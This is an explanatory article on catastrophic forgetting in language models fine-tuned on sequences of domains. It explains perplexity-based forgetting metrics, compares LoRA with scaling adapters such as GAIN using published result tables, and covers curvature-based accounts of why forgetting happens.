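# Catastrophic forgetting when language models are fine-tuned on a sequence of domains, and how adapter methods differ

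## Adapting a language model to one domain after another

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of ability on earlier material when it trains on new material. It affects language models when a developer fine-tunes a general model (trains it further on a narrower body of text) on one domain after another, such as medical abstracts, then legal documents, then fiction. By the end, the model often predicts medical text worse than it did just after the medical training, and sometimes worse than before any fine-tuning. The size of the loss depends partly on which weights (the numbers that training adjusts) the developer allows to change, and how. Adapter methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a much smaller set of new numbers. Researchers disagree about which of these methods causes the least forgetting. A model may also forget little because it learned little from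 the new text, so a measure of forgetting is hard to interpret without a measure of learning.

### Prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), an illustrative model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and 0.08 to "that". Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining repeats this prediction over a very large corpus, and after each batch of text an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to give more probability to the tokens that came next. The model also learns grammar, facts and some arithmetic, because they help it predict the next token.

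The quantity that training pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the next word in the example was "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82; if it was "that", the loss is about 2.53. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. For a text of T tokens, the standard formula, which Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) give in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning in language models, is the average:

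L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Perplexity is the exponential of that average, e^L, and researchers compute it on text held out from training. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) interprets it as the geometric mean of the number of real choices the model has at each token. Perplexity is 1 if the model always gives the right token a probability of 1, and infinite if it gives even one correct token a probability of zero.

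A loss of 3.0 nats per token gives a perplexity of e^3.0, about 20.1, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. If the loss rises to 3.1, perplexity rises to about 22.2. From any starting point, adding 0.1 nats raises perplexity by 10.5%, since e^0.1 is about 1.105, and subtracting 0.1 nats lowers it by 9.5%. Most of the results on forgetting are percentage changes in perplexity, and a perplexity 20% above its starting value means about 0.18 nats of extra loss per token.

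Perplexity has two weaknesses as a way to compare methods. It depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so raw values from models with different vocabularies are not comparable, though the percentage change within one model avoids this problem. It also measures how well a model fits a text rather than its skill in the subject. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), whose benchmark *Paloma* measures perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code, warn against assuming that a better fit brings the skills that the writers of those texts value. One model they tested had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers from one open corpus and 14 on an overlapping collection of academic papers from another. Both the writing itself and the way a corpus's compilers clean and format it can affect the score.

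### Domains in sequence

Magnusson and colleagues use "domain" to mean a slice of a dataset with its own recognisable distribution of language, such as Wikipedia articles about the visual arts or a Reddit forum on building computers. Here, a domain is a body of one kind of text used for one stage of training. Sequential domain adaptation means fine-tuning one model on several domains in turn, without going back to earlier ones.

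*Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* (Yıldız, Punia and colleagues, 2024) defines this process formally. A model M₀ is pretrained on a broad corpus D₀. Training M₀ on the first domain D₁ yields M₁, training M₁ on D₂ yields M₂, and so on. The training objective is always next-token prediction, and each corpus becomes unavailable once the model has trained on it. If D₁ is medical abstracts, D₂ is encyclopedia articles and D₃ is financial text, the result is a single model, M₃, that must handle all three kinds of text without a label identifying which kind it is given.

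M₁ may be worse than M₀ at general abilities such as commonsense reasoning, because the medical training disrupted what the model learned in pretraining. M₃ may also be worse at medical abstracts than M₁ was, because the later stages undid the medical training. In *Continual Learning of Large Language Models*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) call the loss of general knowledge "vertical forgetting" and the loss of performance on earlier tasks in the sequence "horizontal forgetting".

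Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *CPR for LLMs*, measured drops of 3.4% to 14.5% in general capability after fine-tuning models on a single target domain. Liu, Tan and Fleming (2026), in *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, report 42.41 points on their "max-drop" measure after training a model with three billion weights on a sequence of mathematics domains without protection against forgetting.

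A model trained on one domain after another can lose nearly everything it gained and still be no worse than when it started. Yıldız and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 774 million weights, on 159 domains, ordered so that similar ones followed each other. Before this training, its average perplexity across the domains was 18.89 (lower is better). The average was 14.33 when each domain was tested just after the model had trained on it, but 18.68 at the end of the sequence. Comparing only the original and final models would miss most of this gain and loss. When the researchers shuffled the order, the immediate gain was smaller (15.13), but the final model kept nearly half of it (17.19).

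There is also some doubt about how much pretrained ability models lose outside the laboratory. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) identified the individual benchmark questions that models answered correctly before further training and wrongly after it. They included the coding and mathematics versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which were made by continued pretraining on very large domain corpora. These models showed low to moderate forgetting, less than the researchers had expected from the continual-learning literature, though the mathematics models forgot significantly more than the others. Experiments with a few hundred thousand tokens per domain may therefore exaggerate the forgetting a well-resourced developer would see, but they are closer to the situation of a small team with a modest dataset.

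### The origin of the term, and why anyone trains this way

The problem is older than language models. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) described it in their chapter *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks: The sequential learning problem*, and researchers have used "forgetting" and "interference" interchangeably since. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review by French (1999), recounts their best-known experiment. A small network learned the 17 addition facts that involve one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9, until it answered them all correctly. It then trained on the 17 facts that involve two. Its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, and to 1% after five more. By the fifteenth round, it could not answer any of them correctly.

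The word "catastrophic" contrasted the networks with people, who forget old word pairs gradually as they learn new ones. McCloskey and Cohen, and Roger Ratcliff in a paper the following year, attributed the forgetting to a network's use of a single set of weights for everything. Sharing weights lets the network generalise from one example to another, but also lets new examples overwrite old ones. Language models share their weights in the same way, but unlike the small addition network, they are pretrained, which probably helps. French describes work from the 1990s in which earlier training on random samples from a highly structured domain made the catastrophic effect disappear. Pretraining on a broad corpus is somewhat similar, and forgetting in language models is usually partial.

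A developer could avoid much of the trouble by pooling all the text and training once, but this is often impossible or too expensive. New events and usages keep appearing, and Chen and colleagues add that privacy rules restrict what a developer may collect and that pretraining costs too much to repeat often on updated data. Different organisations may also own the data. Shi and colleagues describe a supply chain in which one organisation pretrains a model and another, such as a hospital, adapts it with its own data. The hospital may have no access to the pretraining corpus, and whoever adapts the model next may have no access to the hospital's records.

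Shi and colleagues point out that large institutions can usually afford to store all their old data. They add that several studies with full access to old data found that replay, which mixes a little of it back into training, was enough to control forgetting. Of the 41 studies they reviewed that adapted language models to a domain by further pretraining, only one, Meta's Code Llama, used two such stages in a row. As of 2024, long sequences of domains were more common in experiments than in released models.

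### The weights that adapters change

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model holds a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token, and each layer computes an update from the hidden states and adds it to them. Most of that computation is multiplication by weight matrices. A matrix W turns an input x, written as a column of numbers, into the output Wx.

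Every layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. In the attention block, three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, convert each token's hidden state into a query, a key and a value. How closely one token's query matches another token's key determines how much of the other token's value the first token receives. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and a fourth matrix, the output projection W_O, combines their results and returns them to the hidden state. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Its up-projection, W_up, expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, a simple nonlinear function acts on each number, and the down-projection, W_down, returns the list to its original length.

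In GPT-2 Large the hidden state has 1,280 entries, the expanded list has 5,120, and there are 36 layers. The six matrices together account for about 708 million of the model's 774 million weights. (Newer models such as Llama and Mistral have a further "gate" matrix in the feed-forward block.)

Three families of methods differ in what they may do to such a matrix.

Full fine-tuning trains every weight, so W can change by any matrix of the same shape:

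W → W + ΔW

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes W and adds the product of two thin trained matrices, where B has only r columns, A has only r rows, and r is the rank:

W → W + BA

Scaling-based methods freeze W and train only multipliers, which sit on the diagonal of a matrix S that is zero everywhere else:

W → SW or W → WS

SW multiplies each output of the matrix by its own factor, and WS does the same to each input. One such method, (IA)³, scales the keys, the values and the feed-forward activations. *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced another, GAIN, which scales the inputs to W_O. A larger version, GAIN-FFN, also scales the inputs to W_down, so both have the form WS. (In the paper, the W_O case appears as SW_O because the input is placed to the left of that matrix, but the operation is the same.) All the factors start at 1, so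 training begins from the unchanged pretrained model, and afterwards the developer can permanently multiply them into W.

The families differ greatly in how much they train, as the counts for GPT-2 Large show.

| Method | New weight matrix | Numbers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | W + ΔW | 774 million |
| LoRA, rank 8, on W_O only | W + BA | 737,280 |
| GAIN-FFN | WS | 230,400 |
| GAIN | WS | 46,080 |

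Yao and colleagues make the strongest claim for scaling. They adapted five models, with 774 million to 70 billion parameters, to eight domains in turn. Compared with the pretrained model, GAIN-FFN lowered perplexity on the earlier domains by 7% to 13%, while LoRA raised it by 18% to 36%.

Their run on GPT-2 Large starts with medical abstracts, then Wikipedia articles, then financial text, with about 200,000 tokens of each. Under LoRA with rank 1, medical perplexity fell to 9.8% below the pretrained level after the medical stage. After the Wikipedia stage it was 32.5% above that level, so the model had lost the medical improvement and some of its original ability with medical text. The financial stage reduced it to 7.2% above. Under GAIN, at the same learning rate, medical perplexity after the three stages was 2.9%, 3.0% and 2.9% below the pretrained level. GAIN kept its medical improvement,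 but that improvement was less than a third of LoRA's initial one.

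## How forgetting is measured

The medical figures for LoRA and GAIN come from one column of a larger table. Researchers test the model on every domain after each training stage, including domains it has not trained on yet, and record the results with one row per stage and one column per domain. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) set out this layout for image classifiers, with accuracy in the cells. For language models, the cells usually hold perplexity or its percentage change from the pretrained model.

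If the columns follow the training order, each diagonal cell holds the result for a domain straight after the model trained on it, which measures learning. The cells below the diagonal hold results for domains the model trained on earlier, and forgetting is the difference between one of these cells and the diagonal cell in the same column. The cells above the diagonal hold results for domains the model has not yet trained on, where any change is a side effect of training on other text. A full table for eight domains takes only 64 tests per method. Yıldız and colleagues used 159 domains and ran 12,561 tests per model and training order to fill in only the part below the diagonal.

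### From the table to single numbers

Number the domains in training order, so that the model trains on domain d at stage d, and let T be the number of stages. Write P(t, d) for the perplexity on domain d after stage t, and P(0, d) for the pretrained model's perplexity. The percentage change against the pretrained model is

C(t, d) = 100 × [P(t, d) − P(0, d)] / P(0, d)

The main measures follow from it:

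In-domain change of domain d = C(d, d)

Final change on earlier domains = [C(T, 1) + … + C(T, T−1)] / (T − 1)

Lost gain of domain d = C(T, d) − C(d, d)

A negative in-domain or final change means the model predicts the text better than the pretrained model did. A positive lost gain means the model has got worse at a domain since it finished training on it. The average final change and average lost gain exclude the last domain, because no training follows it. Over the remaining domains, the average final change equals the average in-domain change plus the average lost gain, so a model that learns a lot and loses some of it can have the same final change as one that learns less and keeps it all.

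Backward transfer, or BWT, is the accuracy counterpart of lost gain, with the sign reversed. If R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define

BWT = [1/(T − 1)] Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], summing over i from 1 to T − 1

Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the end of training on each task and the end of the whole sequence. A large negative value is catastrophic forgetting. "Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning" reports average final accuracy alongside BWT, and one of its experiments shows why this is useful. In it, a small network was trained in sequence on 20 sets of handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each set, BWT was −0.08 and average final accuracy was 0.53. With five passes, BWT fell to −0.40 and final accuracy to 0.43. These figures imply that accuracy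 just after training on each set rose from about 0.61 to about 0.81. The network trained with one pass therefore forgot less but had also learned less, although its final accuracy was higher.

Ganguli (2026), in *TFGN*, adapts backward transfer to perplexity by dividing each loss by the just-trained perplexity:

BWT = −[1/(T − 1)] Σ [P(T, d) − P(d, d)] / P(d, d), summing over d from 1 to T − 1

Lost gain instead divides the rise in perplexity by the pretrained perplexity, which can change the result greatly. One of Ganguli's baselines was a model with eight billion weights, trained from scratch on prose, then Python code, then mathematics. Its perplexity on Python was 1,339 after the prose stage, fell to 7.90 after Python training, and rose to 12.97 after the mathematics stage. That rise is a 64% deterioration relative to the level just after Python training, but a lost gain of only 0.4 percentage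 points relative to the original 1,339. Lost gain would be nearly useless here, though it is a reasonable measure when a pretrained model adapts to ordinary English text and perplexity falls by at most 30%.

Both measures use the just-trained result as the high point, which it may not be. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compare the final accuracy with the best accuracy at any earlier stage:

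Maximum forgetting = [1/(T − 1)] Σ [max R(l, i) − R(T, i)], with the maximum over all stages l before T

In their example, accuracy on a first task is 0.7 after its own training, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after three more tasks. Maximum forgetting is 0.3, but backward transfer shows a loss of only 0.2 because it ignores the temporary rise to 0.8. For perplexity, where lower is better, the maximum becomes a minimum and the subtraction is reversed. Ganguli also reports a "forgetting measure", but it compares perplexity just after training on a task with the worst perplexity at any later stage, so it is not comparable to maximum forgetting despite the similar name.

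Forward transfer is the effect of training so far on a domain that the model has not trained on. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure it one stage before the task's own training, against the accuracy b(i) of a network with random weights:

FWT = [1/(T − 1)] Σ [R(i − 1, i) − b(i)], summing over i from 2 to T

A language model already has abilities from pretraining, so forward transfer is naturally measured against the pretrained model. It is C(d − 1, d), the cell just above the diagonal, and a negative number is an improvement. Other papers use the same term for the result after training on the new task. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines it as the accuracy on a newly learned task minus that of a separate model trained only on that task. Chaudhry and colleagues compare with a model trained on all the data so far at once, and call any shortfall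 "intransigence", an inability to learn the new task. A model can start out better on a domain than the pretrained model and still end up worse than a copy trained only on that domain, so these definitions can disagree about whether earlier training helped.

Yıldız and colleagues report four averages of raw perplexity over all N domains:

Zero-shot = (1/N) Σ P(0, d)

Fine-tuned = (1/N) Σ F(d), where F(d) is the perplexity of a copy of the pretrained model fine-tuned on domain d alone

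Continual pretraining = (1/N) Σ P(d, d)

Last checkpoint = (1/N) Σ P(N, d)

The difference between the zero-shot and continual averages measures learning, and the difference between the continual and last-checkpoint averages measures forgetting. Of the four averages, comparisons of this kind most often leave out the fine-tuned one because it requires a separate model for every domain, but researchers need it to tell whether the earlier stages helped or hindered the later ones. For GPT-2 Large, the fine-tuned average was 14.43, while the continual average was 14.33 in similar order and 15.13 in random order, so training in sequence helped very slightly in similar order and hindered in random order.

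### GPT-2 Large through eight domains

Yao and colleagues publish the full table for their GPT-2 Large run, which used a learning rate of 0.001 for both GAIN and rank-1 LoRA. The model was trained on medical, Wikipedia and financial text, then on books (PG-19), medical exam questions (MedQA), passages from novels (LAMBADA), sentences from film reviews (SST-2), and everyday scenes with a choice of endings (HellaSwag). The figures below come from the diagonal and last row of that table and show the percentage change in perplexity from the pretrained model.

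| Domain, in training order | GAIN, just trained | GAIN, at the end | LoRA, just trained | LoRA, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | −2.9 | −2.2 | −9.8 | +22.6 |
| Wikipedia | −11.0 | −10.3 | −25.2 | +31.0 |
| Financial text | −5.6 | −4.6 | −13.4 | +37.4 |
| Books | −24.0 | −23.5 | −25.5 | −4.5 |
| MedQA | −8.0 | −7.5 | −23.9 | +15.0 |
| LAMBADA | −14.2 | −13.5 | −28.1 | +22.5 |
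| SST-2 | −11.9 | −11.7 | −24.2 | +1.6 |
| HellaSwag | −8.5 | −8.5 | −20.8 | −20.8 |
| Average of the first seven | −11.1 | −10.5 | −21.4 | +17.9 |

The final change on earlier domains is −10.5% for GAIN and +17.9% for LoRA. The average lost gain is 0.6 percentage points for GAIN and 39.4 for LoRA. Ganguli's version of backward transfer is about −0.007 for GAIN and −0.50 for LoRA. The LoRA value means that perplexity on an earlier domain rose by half, on average, after training on that domain ended. LoRA lost at least 21 percentage points on each of the seven domains, while GAIN lost at most 1.0 on any of them.

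LoRA also learned about twice as much as GAIN. Its average in-domain change over all eight domains was −21.4%, against −10.8% for GAIN, so the comparison does not hold learning equal. The books are an exception. Both methods lowered perplexity on them by about a quarter, but by the end GAIN had lost half a point of that improvement and LoRA had lost 21 points. This is evidence against the idea that GAIN keeps its improvements only because they are small. It is not conclusive, because the damage to the books came from the four later stages, and LoRA learned far more than GAIN in each of those.

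The in-domain change also includes the effects of training on earlier domains. GAIN had already lowered LAMBADA perplexity by 5.0% before the LAMBADA stage began, over a third of its eventual 14.2% reduction. With LoRA, HellaSwag perplexity was 24.5% above the pretrained level before the final stage, which brought it down to 20.8% below. Averaged over the seven domains that had a predecessor, the perplexity change just before a domain's own training was −1.2% for GAIN and +6.8% for LoRA. LoRA therefore damaged performance on domains before their own training as well as after it, though that training more than reversed the earlier damage.

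### What "positive transfer" means

Nearly all of GAIN's 10.5% improvement on earlier domains was already there when each domain's own training stage ended, and later training slightly reduced it. No domain's perplexity ever fell more than 0.1 points below its just-trained level. Yao and colleagues call the improvement "positive transfer", which sounds as if training on financial text or film reviews had made the model better at medical abstracts. The table instead shows that GAIN mostly retained what it had already gained on each domain, which is still useful.

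Papers use the term in three senses. For Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, positive backward transfer means that later training makes the model better at an earlier task than it was just after learning it. In Yao and colleagues' usage, it is enough that the model ends up better at earlier domains than the pretrained model was. Positive forward transfer is an improvement on a domain that the model has not yet trained on. Ganguli, for example, reports that a model based on Llama 3.1 8B became 26.8% better at predicting JavaScript after training on Python. (Ganguli discloses the architecture only under a non-disclosure agreement, so other researchers cannot easily check this.)

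One training run can count as positive transfer or as forgetting, depending on which earlier score the final score is compared with. When Yıldız and colleagues shuffled their domains, GPT-2 Large kept nearly half of its gain. They describe the remaining gain as positive backward transfer, and in a separate analysis they measure forgetting from the level reached just after training on a domain. Both comparisons are legitimate, but a reader can't tell from the term alone which one was used.

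### Tests outside the sequence

The evaluation table covers only the domains in the sequence. A developer may care more about whether the model keeps the abilities it had before any fine-tuning, and one way to check is to measure loss on held-out general text. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained a small GPT-2 model on OpenWebText, a public corpus of web pages, and then fine-tuned it on mathematics, instructions or code. Its loss on held-out OpenWebText therefore directly measured how well it retained its pretraining. This loss was about 3.01 nats per token before fine-tuning.

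Researchers who start from somebody else's model often cannot get its pretraining corpus and have to use a substitute, and different substitutes can disagree. When Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on medical abstracts alone, LoRA at a learning rate of 0.001 raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 1.1% but lowered it on LAMBADA by 3.0%. (Their text calls the LAMBADA change a rise. Their table has it as a fall, and so does the eight-domain run at the same point.)

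Accuracy on benchmark questions is closer to what users want from a model, but it is a coarser measure, because a model can become noticeably less certain of the right answer and still choose it. Small models also score close to chance, so their accuracy has little room to fall. In Ganguli's experiments, GPT-2 Medium with the new architecture scored about 34% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%. With 500 test questions, the standard error on that score is about two percentage points, so a small real decline could easily go unnoticed. Ganguli's scoring method takes the ending with the lowest average loss per token as the model's answer, while a widely used evaluation program adjusts for length in characters and gives higher scores. Absolute scores therefore cannot be compared between studies that score differently, though changes within one study are still meaningful.

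Whether a model appears to forget can also depend on the benchmark. Yıldız and colleagues found that arithmetic scores fell during training on Wikipedia while general-knowledge scores rose.

A further option is to measure how far the new model's predictions have moved from the original's, whether or not either model was right. The standard quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original model assigns probability p(w) to each possible next token w, and the new model assigns q(w), it is

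D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

Suppose the original model gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the new model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first word is the one that comes next in the text, both models have the same loss, but the KL divergence between them is 0.04 nats. Researchers can measure this divergence on any text because it doesn't require correct answers. However, it counts improvements as drift along with damage.

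Chaudhry and colleagues use the divergence as a penalty during training. For small weight changes, they approximate it as ½ Σ Fᵢ(Δθᵢ)², where Δθᵢ is the change in weight i and Fᵢ measures how sensitive the predictions are to that weight. Two updates of the same overall size can therefore alter the model's predictions by very different amounts, depending on which weights they change.

Average loss can hide much of the change in loss on individual tokens. Yao and colleagues measured how training GPT-2 Large on medical abstracts changed its loss on individual tokens from four unrelated domains. The changes had a standard deviation of about 0.12 nats under GAIN and 0.30 under LoRA. Under GAIN the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, which is why the averages above the diagonal are close to zero. A change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides a token's probability by about 1.13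 under GAIN and 1.35 under LoRA.

### The learning-forgetting frontier

The amount of forgetting a method causes depends on its training settings, so no single figure describes it. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) notes that a developer can minimise forgetting by leaving the model unchanged, and can maximise learning by changing more weights at a higher learning rate for more steps. Every method covers some range between those extremes. In the eight-domain run, Yao and colleagues also tried LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0003 instead of 0.001. The average in-domain change shrank from −21.4% to −17.5%, and the final change on earlier domains fell from +17.9% to about +9%.

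Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same learning rate can be unfair, because a rate that suits one may be far too high or low for the other. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends a rate of 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, which is more than thirty times lower. A study that used either rate for both methods would mostly measure the effect of a poorly chosen rate on one of them.

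Another way to compare methods is to run each one at many settings and plot every result, with learning on one axis and forgetting on the other. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. A method's learning-forgetting frontier, or Pareto frontier, consists of the results that none of its other results dominate. If one method's frontier lies entirely on the better side of another's, the first method causes less forgetting for any given amount of learning. If the frontiers cross, the better choice depends on how much learning the developer needs.

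Liu and colleagues built their frontiers from a grid of learning rates that included the one at which each method learned best. They also tested partly trained checkpoints, since stopping early is another way to learn less and forget less. When they kept only the best learning rate for each method, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. But over the whole grid, full fine-tuning had the better frontier, because it also forgot less at lower rates.

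*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* varies LoRA's learning rate, its rank, the weight matrices it is applied to, and alpha, a multiplier on the size of the LoRA update. The frontier depends on how thoroughly these settings are searched, so a method tuned with twenty runs has an advantage over one tuned with three.

The final change on earlier domains includes what the model learned about them, so in a plot of final change against in-domain change, more learning improves the score on both axes. Measuring forgetting by lost gain, or by loss on general text from outside the sequence, separates it from learning.

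### Choices that change the result

The point at which a sequence stops can change the sign of the result. In Yao and colleagues' LoRA run, the average change on earlier domains relative to the pretrained model was +32.5% after two stages, −0.6% after three and −3.1% after four, where a negative change is an improvement. A study that stopped after four stages would have reported that LoRA improved earlier domains. Over the next four stages, the average rose to +0.4%, +4.5%, +11.3% and +17.9%. LoRA was forgetting throughout, and the average lost gain had reached 13 points by the fourth stage, but most of the damage relative to the pretrained model occurred in the last four stages.

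Those four stages used benchmark datasets, which are unusual domains because much of their text consists of short items in a repeated format. A model can lower its perplexity by learning the format. Training on MedQA raised LoRA's perplexity on medical abstracts from 4.7% to 15.0% above the pretrained level, even though both datasets are about medicine. The difference in format is a plausible reason, but Yao and colleagues did not test it. Training on a benchmark also spoils it as a test of general ability, so they left HellaSwag out of the sequence when they wanted to use it for that purpose.

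Reid, Zhong and colleagues (2022) defined domains more carefully in *M2D2*, a dataset that Yıldız and colleagues later used. They sorted text by the subject categories of Wikipedia and an archive of academic papers. Each domain has at least a million tokens of test text, and the test sets exclude pages that belong to two domains at the same level.

The order of the domains affects the results. When Yao and colleagues began with Wikipedia and put the medical abstracts second, rank-1 LoRA's final change was +12.2% instead of +17.9%. GAIN's shifted much less, from −10.5% to −9.8%. They also tested GAIN-FFN in eight random orders and found a spread of 1.1 points, but they give no such figure for LoRA, which seems more sensitive to order. Yıldız and colleagues shuffled their domains only once, which they list as a limitation.

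The amount of text per domain varies widely between studies. Yao and colleagues' main runs used 200,000 tokens, the domains in Yıldız and colleagues' experiments averaged about 42 million, and most of Ganguli's runs used a billion. Training on very small amounts of text can produce results that have little to do with forgetting. When Yao and colleagues fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 200,000 tokens, the model's perplexity rose by 62% even on the text it was training on.

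They also repeated the GPT-2 Large sequence with five million tokens per domain, and rank-8 LoRA's final change worsened from +11.7% to +15.7%. The number of training steps stayed the same, so if the batch size was also unchanged, the model processed the same amount of text with less repetition. The in-domain change was nearly the same (−24.3% before and −23.6% after), which fits that explanation. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what longer training would do.

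Averaging raw perplexities across domains gives more weight to the harder ones, because perplexity starts at different levels in different domains. Reid and colleagues measured a pretrained GPT-2's perplexity at 22.7 on statistics papers and 35.1 on papers about art, so the same 10% rise adds 2.3 to the first figure and 3.5 to the second.

Percentage changes in perplexity avoid this, but they give increases more weight than equivalent decreases. If perplexity halves on one domain and doubles on another, the average change is +25%, although the average loss per token has not changed. Researchers can correct for this by averaging the changes in loss and converting the result back into a percentage. For LoRA's eight-domain run, this gives +17.1% instead of +17.9%. The difference is small there, but it grows quickly when perplexity on some domains changes by a factor of two or more.

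Even a well-built average can miss a change in the kind of text a model writes. To compute perplexity, researchers give the model the correct preceding text at every step and score only its next prediction. When the model writes freely, each token it produces becomes part of the context for the next, so a single wrong token can lead it to produce a different kind of document. Ganguli found baseline models that, after a Python training stage, continued ordinary prose prompts with Python code. In the eight-billion-weight baseline, prose perplexity had risen by 52%, from 33.2 to 50.4. That is a serious loss, but the number alone does not show that the model had begun to write code.

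## Why learning a new domain damages earlier ones

Training on a new domain changes weights that the model also uses to predict text from earlier domains. The damage depends on both the direction and the size of that change.

### One training step

The gradient of a loss holds one number for each weight: the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent, the simplest training rule, moves the weights by −ηg_new, where g_new is the gradient on the new domain and η is the learning rate. For a small step, the old domain's loss changes by about

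ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new) + ½ η² (g_newᵀ H_old g_new)

Here g_old is the gradient of the old domain's loss at the same weights. H_old, the Hessian, is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. It describes curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.

The gradient term, −η (g_old · g_new), multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If mostly the same weight changes reduce the loss on both domains, the sum is positive and training on the new domain also lowers the old domain's loss, which is called transfer. If the two domains require opposite changes, the sum is negative and the old domain's loss rises, which is called interference.

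The curvature term adds to the old domain's loss when fine-tuning moves the weights in directions to which that loss is sensitive. For a step of length s in a direction where the old loss has curvature κ, the term equals ½κs². A step of length 0.1 adds 0.05 nats at curvature 10, which raises perplexity by about 5%, but only 0.0005 nats, or about 0.05%, at curvature 0.1.

The curvature term grows with the square of the step, so a small step can help an old domain even where a larger step in the same direction harms it. Suppose the old loss falls at 0.2 nats per unit of length in the direction of the step, with curvature 10. With a step of 0.1, the slope lowers the old loss by 0.02 nats but the curvature raises it by 0.05, so it rises by 0.03 overall. With a step of 0.02, the two effects are 0.004 and 0.002, so the old loss falls by 0.002.

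### A whole training run

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply the same expansion to the entire displacement Δ between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version:

Forgetting ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ(Δ)

‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights moved, and κ(Δ) is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction they moved. The gradient term drops out because the gradient of the pretraining loss is close to zero after long pretraining. This assumption is fair for general text but weaker for a domain the model has trained on only briefly, because the model could still improve there and later training on related text may help.

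Steps in a consistent direction do far more damage than steps that keep changing direction. At a curvature of 0.1, ten steps of 0.1 in one direction move the weights a distance of 1 and raise the loss on the earlier domain by 0.05 nats, a hundred times the increase from one step. Ten steps at right angles to each other move the weights only about 0.32 and raise the loss by about 0.005 nats at the same curvature.

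Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, derived an upper limit on forgetting by replacing κ(Δ) with the largest curvature in any direction. They note that the actual damage in a large network is probably well below this limit, because an arbitrary direction is likely to be nearly perpendicular to the most sensitive one. But training updates do not point in random directions, so *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) splits forgetting into three factors: the squared distance, the average curvature over random directions, and an alignment factor. An alignment of 1 means the update does no more harm than a random one of the same length, and a high value means the new task moves the weights in directions that strongly affect the old one.

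The full Hessian of a language model is too large to store; for GPT-2 Large, it would have about 6 × 10¹⁷ entries. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which also attributes forgetting mainly to curvature, notes that even the Fisher matrix, a common substitute, takes too much computation and memory to estimate and store in full. Researchers have instead tested the curvature explanation by making models less sensitive to changes in their weights and measuring whether they forget less.

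Mirzadeh and colleagues trained small networks on two versions of a handwritten-digit task, with the pixels rearranged differently in each. For each task, they used either ordinary training or settings chosen to find flatter regions, where the curvature is low. The forgetting score was 19.4 when both tasks used ordinary training, 12.5 when only the second used the flatter settings, 4.8 when only the first did, and 1.6 when both did. The flatness of the first task's solution therefore mattered most, as the formula implies, though the settings also affected how far the weights moved.

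Watts and colleagues ran the experiment on language models. Their main method, sharpness-aware minimisation, nudges the weights in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours regions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They pretrained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on code. When the models reached the same loss on code, the pretraining loss had risen by 0.1 with their method and by 0.5 with standard pretraining. The advantage remained when they compared models with equal pretraining loss, so it was not because their model had learned less to begin with.

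Watts and colleagues also used the same method to train a one-billion-weight model, already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion tokens. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it lost 31% less on general benchmarks than a model given the standard version of that extra training. This is good evidence that the starting model's sensitivity affects forgetting. It doesn't show that the quadratic formula accurately predicts the amount of forgetting, and Watts and colleagues acknowledge that low curvature guarantees nothing once the weights move beyond the region where the approximation holds.

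### 159 domains in two orders

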